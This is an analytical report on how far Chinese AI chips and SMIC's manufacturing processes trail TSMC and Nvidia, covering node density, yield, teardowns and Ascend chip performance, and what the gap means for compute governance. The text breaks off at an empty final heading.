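# How far China's AI chips trail the leading edge, and what the gap means for compute governance

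## What is an AI chip made of, and what does a manufacturing node measure?

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the huge volume of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), chips designed by the American company Nvidia made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures nearly all of the world's AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and with several allies it also restricts the machines and components for making them. Chinese companies have been building their own supply chain, in which Huawei is the leading chip designer and SMIC the leading manufacturer. Their chips are less powerful than Nvidia's and far fewer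 in number.

The size of that gap matters for compute governance, which means regulating AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting the computing power ("compute") it needs. Export controls on chips are one form. Another is a law that places duties on any developer whose model took more than a set amount of computation to train. Controls on chip supply depend on having few suppliers. If one manufacturer makes every advanced chip, the governments with authority over it can decide who gets chips and on what terms. A second manufacturer outside their authority weakens that power to a degree that depends on how many chips it makes and how good they are.

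### From design to data centre

People use "chip" for both a die, which is one piece of patterned silicon, and the finished package, which in AI hardware usually holds several dies.

To design a chip, engineers decide what the circuit should do, describe its logic in an abstract model, and use specialised software to turn the model into a physical layout. For a cutting-edge AI chip, this takes a year or longer, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The layout is specific to one manufacturing process, because the designers work from a kit of technical data that the foundry (a company that manufactures chips for other firms) supplies for that process. A designer that loses its foundry therefore cannot simply take the same files to another one.

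The foundry works on wafers, discs of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across. It builds the circuit in layers, first the transistors, which are the switches that do the computing, and then the metal wiring that joins them. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a mask carrying the pattern, develops the coating like a photograph, and etches away the material left uncovered. After hundreds of steps, the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits. A packaging plant cuts it into dies and tests each one.

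Lithography, the printing step, limits how fine the pattern can be, and that limit depends heavily on the wavelength of the light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (a nanometre, or nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and can print fine lines in one exposure that DUV machines can produce only through multi-patterning, which takes several rounds of printing, deposition and etching for a single layer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC makes its most advanced chips with DUV alone.

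A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply data quickly. HBM is a stack of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of a computer, connected vertically through the silicon. The stack sits beside the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and thousands of short wires link the two. This arrangement provides far more bandwidth than memory elsewhere on a circuit board. Bandwidth matters a great deal when a language model is producing text, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory. HBM is also the most expensive component of an AI chip.

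Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one device. The parts sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon that contains only wiring. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Packaging used to mostly protect the die and give it connectors. It now also adds performance, because a single logic die cannot be larger than about 850 mm². Nvidia's Blackwell gets around that limit by combining two large logic dies, placed side by side, with eight stacks of HBM.

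The finished packages go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks, where fast links let many chips work on one model. Nvidia's current racks each connect 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks.

Nvidia names its main suppliers in its *2026 Annual Report*. The evidence on Huawei's suppliers is more scattered. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei relies on SMIC for all its high-volume chips, including its Ascend AI chips. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, cites a teardown of the leading 2025 model, the Ascend 910C, that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. It is least certain who does the packaging. In 2024 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese firms JCET and Tongfu would do CoWoS-type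 packaging as part of a project between Huawei and the memory maker XMC, but Huawei denied the partnership.

| Stage | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm |
| Logic dies | TSMC, with Samsung as a further foundry | SMIC, plus a stock of TSMC dies |
| Lithography | EUV and DUV | DUV at SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | CXMT and XMC in China, plus stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
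| Packaging | CoWoS | Chinese firms, reportedly JCET and Tongfu |
| Servers and racks | Hon Hai, Wistron, Fabrinet | Huawei's own systems, such as CloudMatrix 384 |

So the second supply chain is not yet fully separate from the first.

### Node names, density and power

A node, or process, is a generation of manufacturing technology. Foundries have long labelled nodes in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. Until the mid-1990s the label was a real measurement. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* traces it to two roughly equal dimensions: the length of the transistor's gate, which switches the current on and off, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. Each generation shrank both by about 30%. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, each transistor took up about half the area, and about twice as many fitted on the same silicon.

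After that, the dimensions stopped matching each other and the node name. Transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates. At Intel's 22 nm node, in 2011, the gates were 26 nm long, the half-distance between wires was 40 nm, and the thin silicon fins that carry the current were 8 nm wide. Foundries still lowered the number with each generation. On the industry roadmap that Moore cites, a "5 nm" chip has its gates 48 nm apart and its wires 36 nm apart. SMIC's own process names, N+2 and N+3, don't include a nanometre figure, so outsiders assign one, and they do not quite agree. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calls N+3 a third-generation 7 nm process, while Epoch AI also puts it in a looser "5–7 nm" class.

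A single real dimension can mislead as badly as the node label. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip made on the N+3 process and measured its finest wires. The wires were 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in the chips Intel now ships on its more advanced 18A process. Yet N+3 fits 38% fewer transistors into a given area than Intel's densest 18A circuits. These wires only make connections inside very small blocks of circuitry, and the rest of the chip depends on the layers above.

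Transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²), is a better measure, but it also requires a convention because some circuits pack transistors more tightly than others. Ahmad and Wagner use a formula that Mark Bohr of Intel advocated in 2017. It averages the densities of two very common circuits, giving a simple four-transistor gate a weight of 60% and a larger circuit called a scan flip-flop a weight of 40%. Memory on the logic die packs much more tightly than either (one test array on TSMC's 5 nm process reached the equivalent of 286 MTr/mm²), so two density figures are comparable only if they count the same kind of circuit.

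Density measures how much circuitry fits in a space, not how much electricity it uses. A single AI chip uses around 1,000 watts at full load, so electricity is a serious constraint on a data centre. Power efficiency, the computing a chip does per watt, has to be measured by testing working chips. Ahmad and Wagner measured SMIC's N+3 process as slightly denser than TSMC's older N6, at 113 against 108 MTr/mm², but concluded that SMIC had achieved this by accepting lower efficiency, greater complexity and less control over the process. Test results also depend on both the foundry's work and the designer's. The teardown team blames the phone chip's poor performance against its rivals partly on the process and partly on Huawei's processor cores.

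### Yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. It decides how many saleable chips a foundry gets from each wafer, and large dies suffer most. The simplest model assumes that defects fall at random, with the same average number on every square millimetre, and that a single one ruins a die. The yield is then

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the defect density. With area in the exponent, doubling the size of a die squares its yield, so a design that yields 50% would yield 25% at twice the size.

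Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of the dies are good for the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. The formula then gives D ≈ 0.0026 defects per mm², or one defect for every 384 mm² of silicon. At the same defect density, the yields for larger dies are as follows.

| Die area | Example | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² | Kirin 9020 phone chip | 70% (assumed) |
| 400 mm² | each logic die of the Ascend 950 | about 35% |
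| 665 mm² | each logic die of the Ascend 910C | about 18% |
| 800 mm² | close to the largest possible die | about 12% |

The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, succeeds the 910C. Both have two logic dies, but the 950's are much smaller, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably because of yield. The smaller dies would more than triple the number of chips per wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Ignoring waste around the edge, it has room for 106 of the 910C's 665 mm² dies, of which about 19 would work, enough for nine chips. It has room for 176 of the 950's 400 mm² dies, of which about 62 would work, enough for 31 chips.

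Actual yields can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. They can be higher because defects tend to cluster, which spares more dies than an even scatter would, and because designers can switch off a faulty block and sell the rest of the die. Packaging lowers yields, since one bad joint can waste several good dies along with their memory. Epoch AI assumes that one package in five fails when it estimates how much foreign HBM Huawei has used from its stockpile. SemiAnalysis describes yields on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes as poor.

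### Counting in H100-equivalents

A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power when one chip can do many times the work of another, so counts are usually converted into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but chips calculate faster with them. The Ascend 950DT, one of two versions of the 950, performs about 1,000 trillion of these operations per second, so it counts as about half an H100-equivalent.

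Even this simple division can involve guesswork for Chinese chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports finding 16-bit ratings for the older Ascend 910B that range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. It found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C and assumed one about double the 16-bit rating.

The larger problem is that H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed. They leave out memory, so the two versions of the Ascend 950, which share the same logic die, have the same value even though the 950DT can move 4 terabytes a second to and from its memory and the 950PR only 1.6. They also leave out software and the links between chips. Software can matter more than the hardware. In a SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip with one program for running models and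 9,228 with another.

The choice of number format can also change the answer by a factor of two or more. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026 production as China. The range is wide because the estimate depends on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated at their 8-bit or 4-bit speeds.

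Epoch AI now also publishes an index for inference, the running of trained models, that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, world capacity for inference by AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects H100-equivalents to overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in use, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, but Huawei's share of output is larger when measured by memory bandwidth instead.

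## How far behind TSMC is China's best manufacturing process?

By transistor density, SMIC's best process is about five years behind TSMC. That process, N+3, first appeared in Huawei phones in late 2025 and packs transistors slightly more tightly than TSMC's N6, which entered volume production in 2020. TSMC now has three denser generations in production (N5, N3 and N2). SMIC has not yet shipped anything as dense as N5, which also dates from 2020, so the lag is growing. The gap in power efficiency is even wider, though the process accounts for only part of it.

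### Inside the Kirin 9030

According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, SMIC had published no roadmap naming a process beyond N+2 when the Kirin 9030 phone chip appeared, so outsiders had to buy the phones and cut up the chips to learn how they were made. Ahmad and Wagner did this for their June 2026 teardown. For comparison, they took apart the Helio G99, which TSMC makes on N6 for phones costing about $100. Both chips are made on processes that descend from 7 nm technology, but only TSMC could buy the best Western equipment.

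The team cut thin slices through the logic and memory of each chip and imaged them with a transmission electron microscope, which passes a beam of electrons through the sample. Slices in one direction show the transistors' fins and every second layer of wiring above them, and perpendicular slices show the gates and the remaining layers. Because some features are only a few nanometres across and the team measured only a handful of slices, they treat the absolute sizes as approximate and trust the differences between the two chips more.

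The density figures follow from two of these measurements. Chip designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of equal height that they lay out in rows. A cell's area depends on its height and on the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next. The gate pitch is 57 nm on both processes, but N+3's cells are 228 nm tall and N6's densest cells are 240 nm. The shorter cells account for all of SMIC's density advantage, since the ratio of the heights and the ratio of the densities (113.4 to 107.7 MTr/mm²) are both 1.053.

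SMIC made the cell shorter partly by putting the electrical contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which N6 does not do. Older designs put the contact off to one side. Like TSMC, SMIC also gives each transistor only two fins, which saves space but weakens the current. TSMC offers its N6 customers a larger three-fin cell for circuits where speed matters most. Ahmad and Wagner found only the two-fin cell in the Kirin 9030, even in its fastest core.

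SMIC's fins compare well with TSMC's. They are taller and narrower, with a height about 9.5 times their width, compared with 7.8 times on TSMC's N6. This shape gives the gate better control over the current but makes the fins more fragile and harder to produce evenly. Memory cells on the logic die shrank by about 19% from N+2 to N+3, but N+2's cells were unusually large for a 7 nm process, so part of that reduction was SMIC catching up with other 7 nm processes.

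The finest wires in Intel's current 18A chips are further apart than N+3's, although Intel's process allows a pitch as small as 32 nm. Intel uses the looser spacing because its current laptop chips rely heavily on larger cells built for speed. It has also moved the power supply wires to the back of the wafer, which frees space at the front for signals and removes much of the need to pack the wires tightly. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, 18A also has a newer type of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. SMIC has neither technology in production, and tight wire spacing is one of its few remaining ways to save space.

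TechInsights, which specialises in chip teardowns, examined the Kirin 9030 six months before Ahmad and Wagner. Its *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concluded that N+3 was "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), published a week later, described the process as "approaching 5nm-class". The two descriptions are compatible, since Ahmad and Wagner treat about 138 MTr/mm² as the density of TSMC's N5, which would make N+3 18% less dense.

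### Printing 32 nm lines with 193 nm light

The finest pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is, in theory,

p = λ / (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The best DUV machines have an NA of 1.35, so p = 193 / 2.7, or about 71.5 nm. In practice, the limit is closer to 80 nm. For a standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, the theoretical figure is about 20 nm.

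To get below the DUV limit, a foundry can use self-aligned double patterning:

1. It prints parallel lines at a pitch the machine can manage and etches them into a temporary layer.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over everything: the tops of the lines, their sides and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from the tops and the floor but leaves it standing on the sides.
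4. It removes the original lines. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, so there are now twice as many lines at half the pitch.
5. It uses the walls as a stencil to etch the layer below.

Quadruple patterning repeats steps 2 to 4, using the walls from step 4 as the new starting lines. Ahmad and Wagner worked out from the repeating patterns in their slices that SMIC makes N+3's fins this way. SMIC prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm, then the first round reduces the pitch to 64 nm and the second to 32 nm. The finest wires, at a pitch of 32.5 nm, would start from a printed pitch of 130 nm. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, need only double patterning. TSMC's N6 has no wires fine enough to need quadruple patterning, and it also uses EUV for several layers.

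The method produces only long parallel lines, so the foundry needs further masks to cut them into separate wires, and every mask means another exposure. Each extra round also adds deposition, etching and cleaning. All of this keeps the wafer in the factory longer and takes up machine time that could go to other wafers.

Alignment gets harder too, because each new mask has to line up with the pattern already there. N+3's finest wires are 21.5 to 24 nm wide, with gaps of about 10 nm between them, so a cut that is off by a few nanometres can miss its wire or damage the next one. Quadruple patterning also tends to produce lines of slightly different widths, depending on which wall each came from, and the Kirin 9030's wires do alternate in width. Wires of different widths have different resistances, which makes the circuit's timing harder to control.

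These small risks compound. If a process had 50 extra steps and each ruined 0.2% of the dies, about 90% of the dies (0.998^50) would survive the added steps.

SMIC's yield and cost per wafer are much harder to determine than its transistor dimensions, because phone teardowns only examine chips that worked. Ahmad and Wagner judge that N+3 does not match N6 in cost or maturity. The quadruple patterning in their images supports this, but the images cannot show how many dies failed.

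The uncertainty matters because yield strongly affects cost. If SMIC had half as many defects as Epoch AI's illustrative figures imply, the yield of a 400 mm² die would rise from about 35% to 59%. Each wafer would then produce 68% more working dies, and each die would cost about 40% less, with no change to the transistors. SMIC could therefore gain a great deal by getting better at the processes it already has. The Hua Hong group will have to learn them too, since the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to it, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

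### The lag in years

According to TSMC's technology pages, volume production began in 2020 for N5, in 2022 for N3 and in the fourth quarter of 2025 for N2. TSMC's 2024 annual report counts 2024 as N6's fifth year of volume production, so N6 also started in 2020. The SMIC dates below are when Huawei products with chips made on each process appeared. TechInsights first found N+2 in August 2023, in the Mate 60 Pro phone, according to its *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025). Chips enter production some months before the phones go on sale, so the table slightly overstates the lag.

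| Density class | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm class | N7, 2018 | N+2, August 2023 | about 5 years |
| about 110 MTr/mm² | N6, 2020 | N+3, late 2025 | about 5 years |
| about 138 MTr/mm² | N5, 2020 | N+4, not yet shipping | 6 years so far |
| 3 nm class | N3, 2022 | none | 4 years so far |
| 2 nm class | N2, late 2025 | none | 1 year so far |

Comparing SMIC's process with N6 understates SMIC's lag, because N6 was a refinement of N7 and TSMC had already moved its most demanding customers to N5 in the same year. The step from N7 to N5, which took TSMC two years, is a better test of pace. SMIC reached the 7 nm class with N+2 in August 2023 and, more than three years later, is still short of N5. SMIC's earlier N+1 process was shipping by 2022, and counting from N+1 would make the original lag about four years and its growth since then larger.

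The number of generations between the two companies has also grown. When N+2 appeared, TSMC's best process was N3, two generations ahead. By the time chips made on N+3 went on sale, TSMC was starting production of N2, three generations ahead.

TSMC's leading-edge processes are about twice as dense as N+3. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that an AMD chip with an N2 die stacked on an N3P die would hold 460.2 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint, an average of 230 million per layer. That average is close to the figure usually quoted for N3P, a later version of N3, which is about 224 MTr/mm². Tom's Hardware reports that N2 is 15% denser than N3E, another version of N3, on chips that mix logic with other circuits, and up to 20% denser on logic alone. TSMC's next process, A16, adds power wiring on the back of the wafer. SemiWiki quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as scheduling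 it for volume production in the second half of 2026.

TSMC has slowed down too. Its transistor density rose from about 138 MTr/mm² in 2020 to about 230 in 2025, or roughly 10% a year. SMIC's density rose by about 22% in the 27 months between N+2 and N+3, or 9% a year. If SMIC could keep up that pace, the lag would stop growing once it had caught up with N5. The lag is growing now because SMIC is slowly making density gains that TSMC made unusually fast.

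快科技's *华为麒麟9050 Pro多核反超A17 Pro，差距缩至3年* (2026) reports that analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, put Huawei's phone chips about three years behind Apple's, down from four in the previous generation. They base this on Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026, which beat the A17 Pro, Apple's 3 nm chip from 2023, in a common benchmark that uses all of a chip's cores. However, Bernstein compared finished phone chips rather than manufacturing processes, and credited the improvement mainly to the chip's architecture.

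Teardowns of the 9050 Pro support that reading. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that the hardware review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open and found two dies bonded together. SMIC makes the die with most of the computing circuits on N+3 and the other, which holds much of the cache memory, on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this, but it fits Huawei's claim, reported by Li (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, that its gains came "at the same process node". So China's most advanced phone chip of 2026 uses the same process as the 2025 one, plus an older process.

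Huawei nevertheless reports that transistor density rose from 155 MTr/mm² in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 in the 9050 Pro, which 快科技 places close to TSMC's first 3 nm process. Huawei counts differently from Ahmad and Wagner, whose formula gives 113.4 for the older chip. The new chip also stacks two layers of transistors, using a technique called LogicFolding, and Huawei divides the transistors in both layers by the footprint of the stack. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* explains that this inflates the result compared with a foundry's figure for a single layer. LogicFolding may well make a better chip, but the transistors in each layer are no more densely packed than before.

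Huawei sells the 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) cites an online commentator who took this as a sign that too few of the finished two-die packages work. That is possible, but the evidence is weak because phone makers often reserve their best chip for their most expensive models anyway.

### Process, core design and the efficiency gap

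In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's low-power cores did 20% more integer work (calculations with whole numbers) than the main core of Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro. Apple's core used 1 watt and Huawei's used 4.5, which makes Apple's 5.4 times as efficient.

A newer process would close only part of that gap. TSMC's N2 needs 25–30% less power than N3E at the same speed. If the two earlier steps, to N5 and then to N3, each saved about as much, moving from an N6-class process to N3 would roughly halve the power. The remaining gap would be a factor of nearly three. Some of it comes from the choice of cores. Huawei's main core is designed for peak speed, and a chip's power rises with its clock speed and roughly with the square of its voltage, so any core is inefficient at its top speed. Apple designed its low-power core to avoid that inefficiency.

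The main core of Apple's M1, which TSMC made on N5 in 2020, is a fairer match because it uses about as much power as Huawei's, 4.5 watts. The M1's core is 57% faster. It does 35% more work per clock cycle, which implies that its clock is about 16% faster (1.57 / 1.35 ≈ 1.16). Work per cycle depends mainly on the core's design, while the clock speed a core can reach at a given power depends heavily on the process. The 16% difference is close to the 10–15% speed gain at the same power that TSMC advertises for a single generation, from N3E to N2. Huawei's core is therefore slower than the M1's more because of its design than because of SMIC's process. Per cycle, it performs about as well as Arm's Cortex-X2, introduced in 2021.

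This division is approximate, because the process also affects the design. A denser process leaves room for wider cores and larger caches, which raise the work done per cycle. Huawei's chips probably also lose some clock speed because its engineers have only two-fin cells to choose from.

Huawei's own chips show how much depends on design. In the Kirin 9030 Pro, made on N+3, the smallest cores did 45% more integer work per unit of energy than their N+2 predecessors, while the middle cores did 7% less. Huawei reports that the 9050 Pro, still on N+3, cut the main core's power by 41% at equal performance. It lowered the core's voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 volts, and since power is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage, that alone would save about a third. If Huawei's own measurements hold up, the redesign saved more power than TSMC promises from N3E to N2, but it also required a second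 die.

### N+4 and N+5

Only estimates exist for SMIC's next two processes. Ahmad and Wagner made theirs in June 2026 by working out which of N+3's dimensions SMIC could still shrink without EUV. Their densities follow from the same arithmetic as before, in which density rises as the product of cell height and gate pitch falls. This table's N+2 figure comes from applying that rule to N+2's dimensions.

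| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | about 93 |
| N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 |
| N+4 (estimate) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8 |
| N+5 (estimate) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 163.6 |

N+4 would match TSMC's N5. To get there, SMIC would reduce the number of the finest wires that fit in each cell's height from five to four, and move the cell's two types of transistor closer together. Intel has already reached a gate pitch of about 54 nm without EUV. The wiring is a harder problem. The pitch of one layer would have to shrink from 40 nm to about 35 nm. Double patterning would require a printed pitch of 70 nm, slightly finer than DUV's theoretical limit of 71.5 nm, so that layer would need quadruple patterning, and another might too.

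Ahmad and Wagner consider each of these changes plausible on its own. They expect the combination to cost more than the step to N+3, leave less room for error and probably take longer. N+3 came about 27 months after N+2. The same interval would bring N+4 to market in early 2028, more than seven years after N5, and on their view it could well be later.

N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done with 18A. SMIC would have to thin the wafer, align a new pattern on the back and connect it to transistors that are not visible from that side, all of which would be new to its production lines. The gate pitch would hardly shrink, because even foundries with EUV have found 48 nm to be the practical limit. Ahmad and Wagner think N+5 could match the density of 18A's larger, speed-oriented cells but would cost much more than competitors' processes. It would still be only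 about 70% as dense as the processes TSMC has in production today.

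## How well do Chinese AI chips perform?

Huawei's best AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 but slightly higher memory bandwidth. Nvidia's current chips are well ahead of both. According to a September 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, the B300, a Blackwell chip, is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic.

The table gives peak speeds in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second. The Ascend 950 figures are those a senior Huawei executive announced a year earlier (Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). Nvidia's memory sizes and 8-bit speeds come from its published specifications.

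| Chip | First shipments | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | early 2025 | 0.78 at 16-bit | none | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 2 | none | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
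| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode. Its 16-bit speed is about 79% of the H100's, based on Huawei's rating of 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 chips.

The first product to use the 950PR, the Atlas 350 card launched in March 2026, fell short of these figures. TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026) gives its speed as 1.56 PFLOPS in 4-bit arithmetic, 22% below the announced speed. Huawei advertised the card as 2.8 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. The H20 is a weak comparison because Nvidia had cut its arithmetic speed to comply with US export rules, though it left the chip's memory bandwidth at 4 TB/s, nearly three times that of the Atlas 350.

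### How the measure changes the gap

Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's 950DT are the most closely matched chips in the two companies' 2026 ranges. Depending on the measure, the B300 is anywhere from no better than the 950DT to nearly seven times as good.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | B300's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit speed | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75× |
| 8-bit speed | 1 PFLOPS | 4.5 PFLOPS | 4.5× |
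| 4-bit speed per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS | 3.4× |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2× |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | none |

The B300's lead is larger at 4 bits because it runs 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, while the 950DT runs it only twice as fast. The H100, however, has no 4-bit mode, so a 950DT can match its peak 8-bit speed when running a model that works well at 4 bits.

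The per-dollar figures use prices of $40,000 for the B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT. The 950DT price is Epoch AI's assumption, as it had no authoritative figure. Huawei has since told customers of a 60% price increase, citing tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If the $20,000 figure predates the increase, a 950DT now costs $32,000, and the B300 would then offer 5.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. Nvidia cannot sell Blackwell chips directly to Huawei's customers, though, so they can't simply switch to the B300.

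Performance per watt is harder to compare, because Huawei's road map doesn't give its chips' power draw. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, built from 910Cs, used more than twice as much electricity per operation as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. Even a Huawei chip that matched Blackwell's efficiency would therefore be far behind Nvidia's newest hardware.

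### Smaller dies and two kinds of memory

Huawei shrank its two logic dies from about 665 mm² each in the 910C to about 400 mm² in the 950, probably to get more working chips from SMIC's wafers. The change cut the chip's logic silicon by 40% and made it somewhat slower. On Epoch AI's scale, which rates the 910C on its 16-bit speed and the 950 on its 8-bit speed, the 910C, from 2025, counts as 0.79 of an H100, and the 950, from 2026, as only 0.51. But the 950 supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which the 910C lacks. A developer who can move a model from 16 bits on the 910C to 4 bits on the 950 would see peak speed rise from 0.78 to 2 PFLOPS.

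Huawei also made two versions of the chip, the 950PR for the first stage of inference, prefill, and the 950DT for the second, decode. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once. Each weight it reads from memory is used for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. During decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to read the weights again, along with stored results from earlier tokens. If the weights took up 100 GB, the 950DT could read them 40 times a second and the 950PR 16 times. When the chip serves many users together, each reading of the weights produces more tokens, but it still has to read each user's stored results separately.

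The 950PR is for prefill and recommendation systems. Huawei describes its memory as a low-cost form of HBM that it designed itself. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. The timing also fits, since CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM when mass production of the chip began in early 2026. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C and half the bandwidth, which is a sensible compromise for prefill. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which doesn't use HBM, has a similar balance of compute and bandwidth, with 2 PFLOPS at 4-bit precision and 1.6 TB/s.

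That leaves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is for decode and training. Huawei's documentation lists a 96 GB version as well as the 144 GB one, both with 4 TB/s of bandwidth. The smaller version probably has the same four stacks, but with eight memory dies in each instead of twelve. CXMT is more likely to be able to make the shorter stacks in volume, so Epoch AI assumes the 950DTs shipped in 2026 have 96 GB.

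### The other Chinese designers

Huawei supplied about half of the Chinese-designed AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, came second with 265,000 chips, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each shipped around 116,000.

T-Head's Zhenwu 810E, unveiled in January 2026, is broadly comparable to the H20 and has 96 GB of an older kind of HBM. Tom's Hardware gives its memory bandwidth as about 700 GB/s, less than a quarter of the H20's. That looks too low, because a chip with 96 GB of this memory would normally have six stacks, which together should provide at least twice that bandwidth. The figure may instead describe the links between chips. Cambricon's main chip, the Siyuan 590, is weaker than Huawei's and Baidu's best. Its successor, the 690, was due in 2026, but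 it was unclear whether Cambricon could get the materials to make it. Baidu announced the M100 for 2026 and the M300 for 2027, and has compared them mainly with its own earlier products.

These companies disclose little about who makes their chips. TSMC made Biren's first AI chip and several of Cambricon's earlier ones, and Samsung made Baidu's first Kunlun chip. US restrictions have since closed off most foreign production. According to press reports, SMIC now makes Cambricon's chips, and a Chinese company makes T-Head's newer ones. The United States blacklisted Biren and Moore Threads in October 2023, which left them dependent on Chinese foundries. MetaX says it makes its C600 with an entirely domestic process and began mass production in May 2026, according to the state newspaper Global Times (Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). The article does not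 name the foundry. If most of these firms now rely on SMIC, they are competing with Huawei for the same production lines.

### CANN and CUDA

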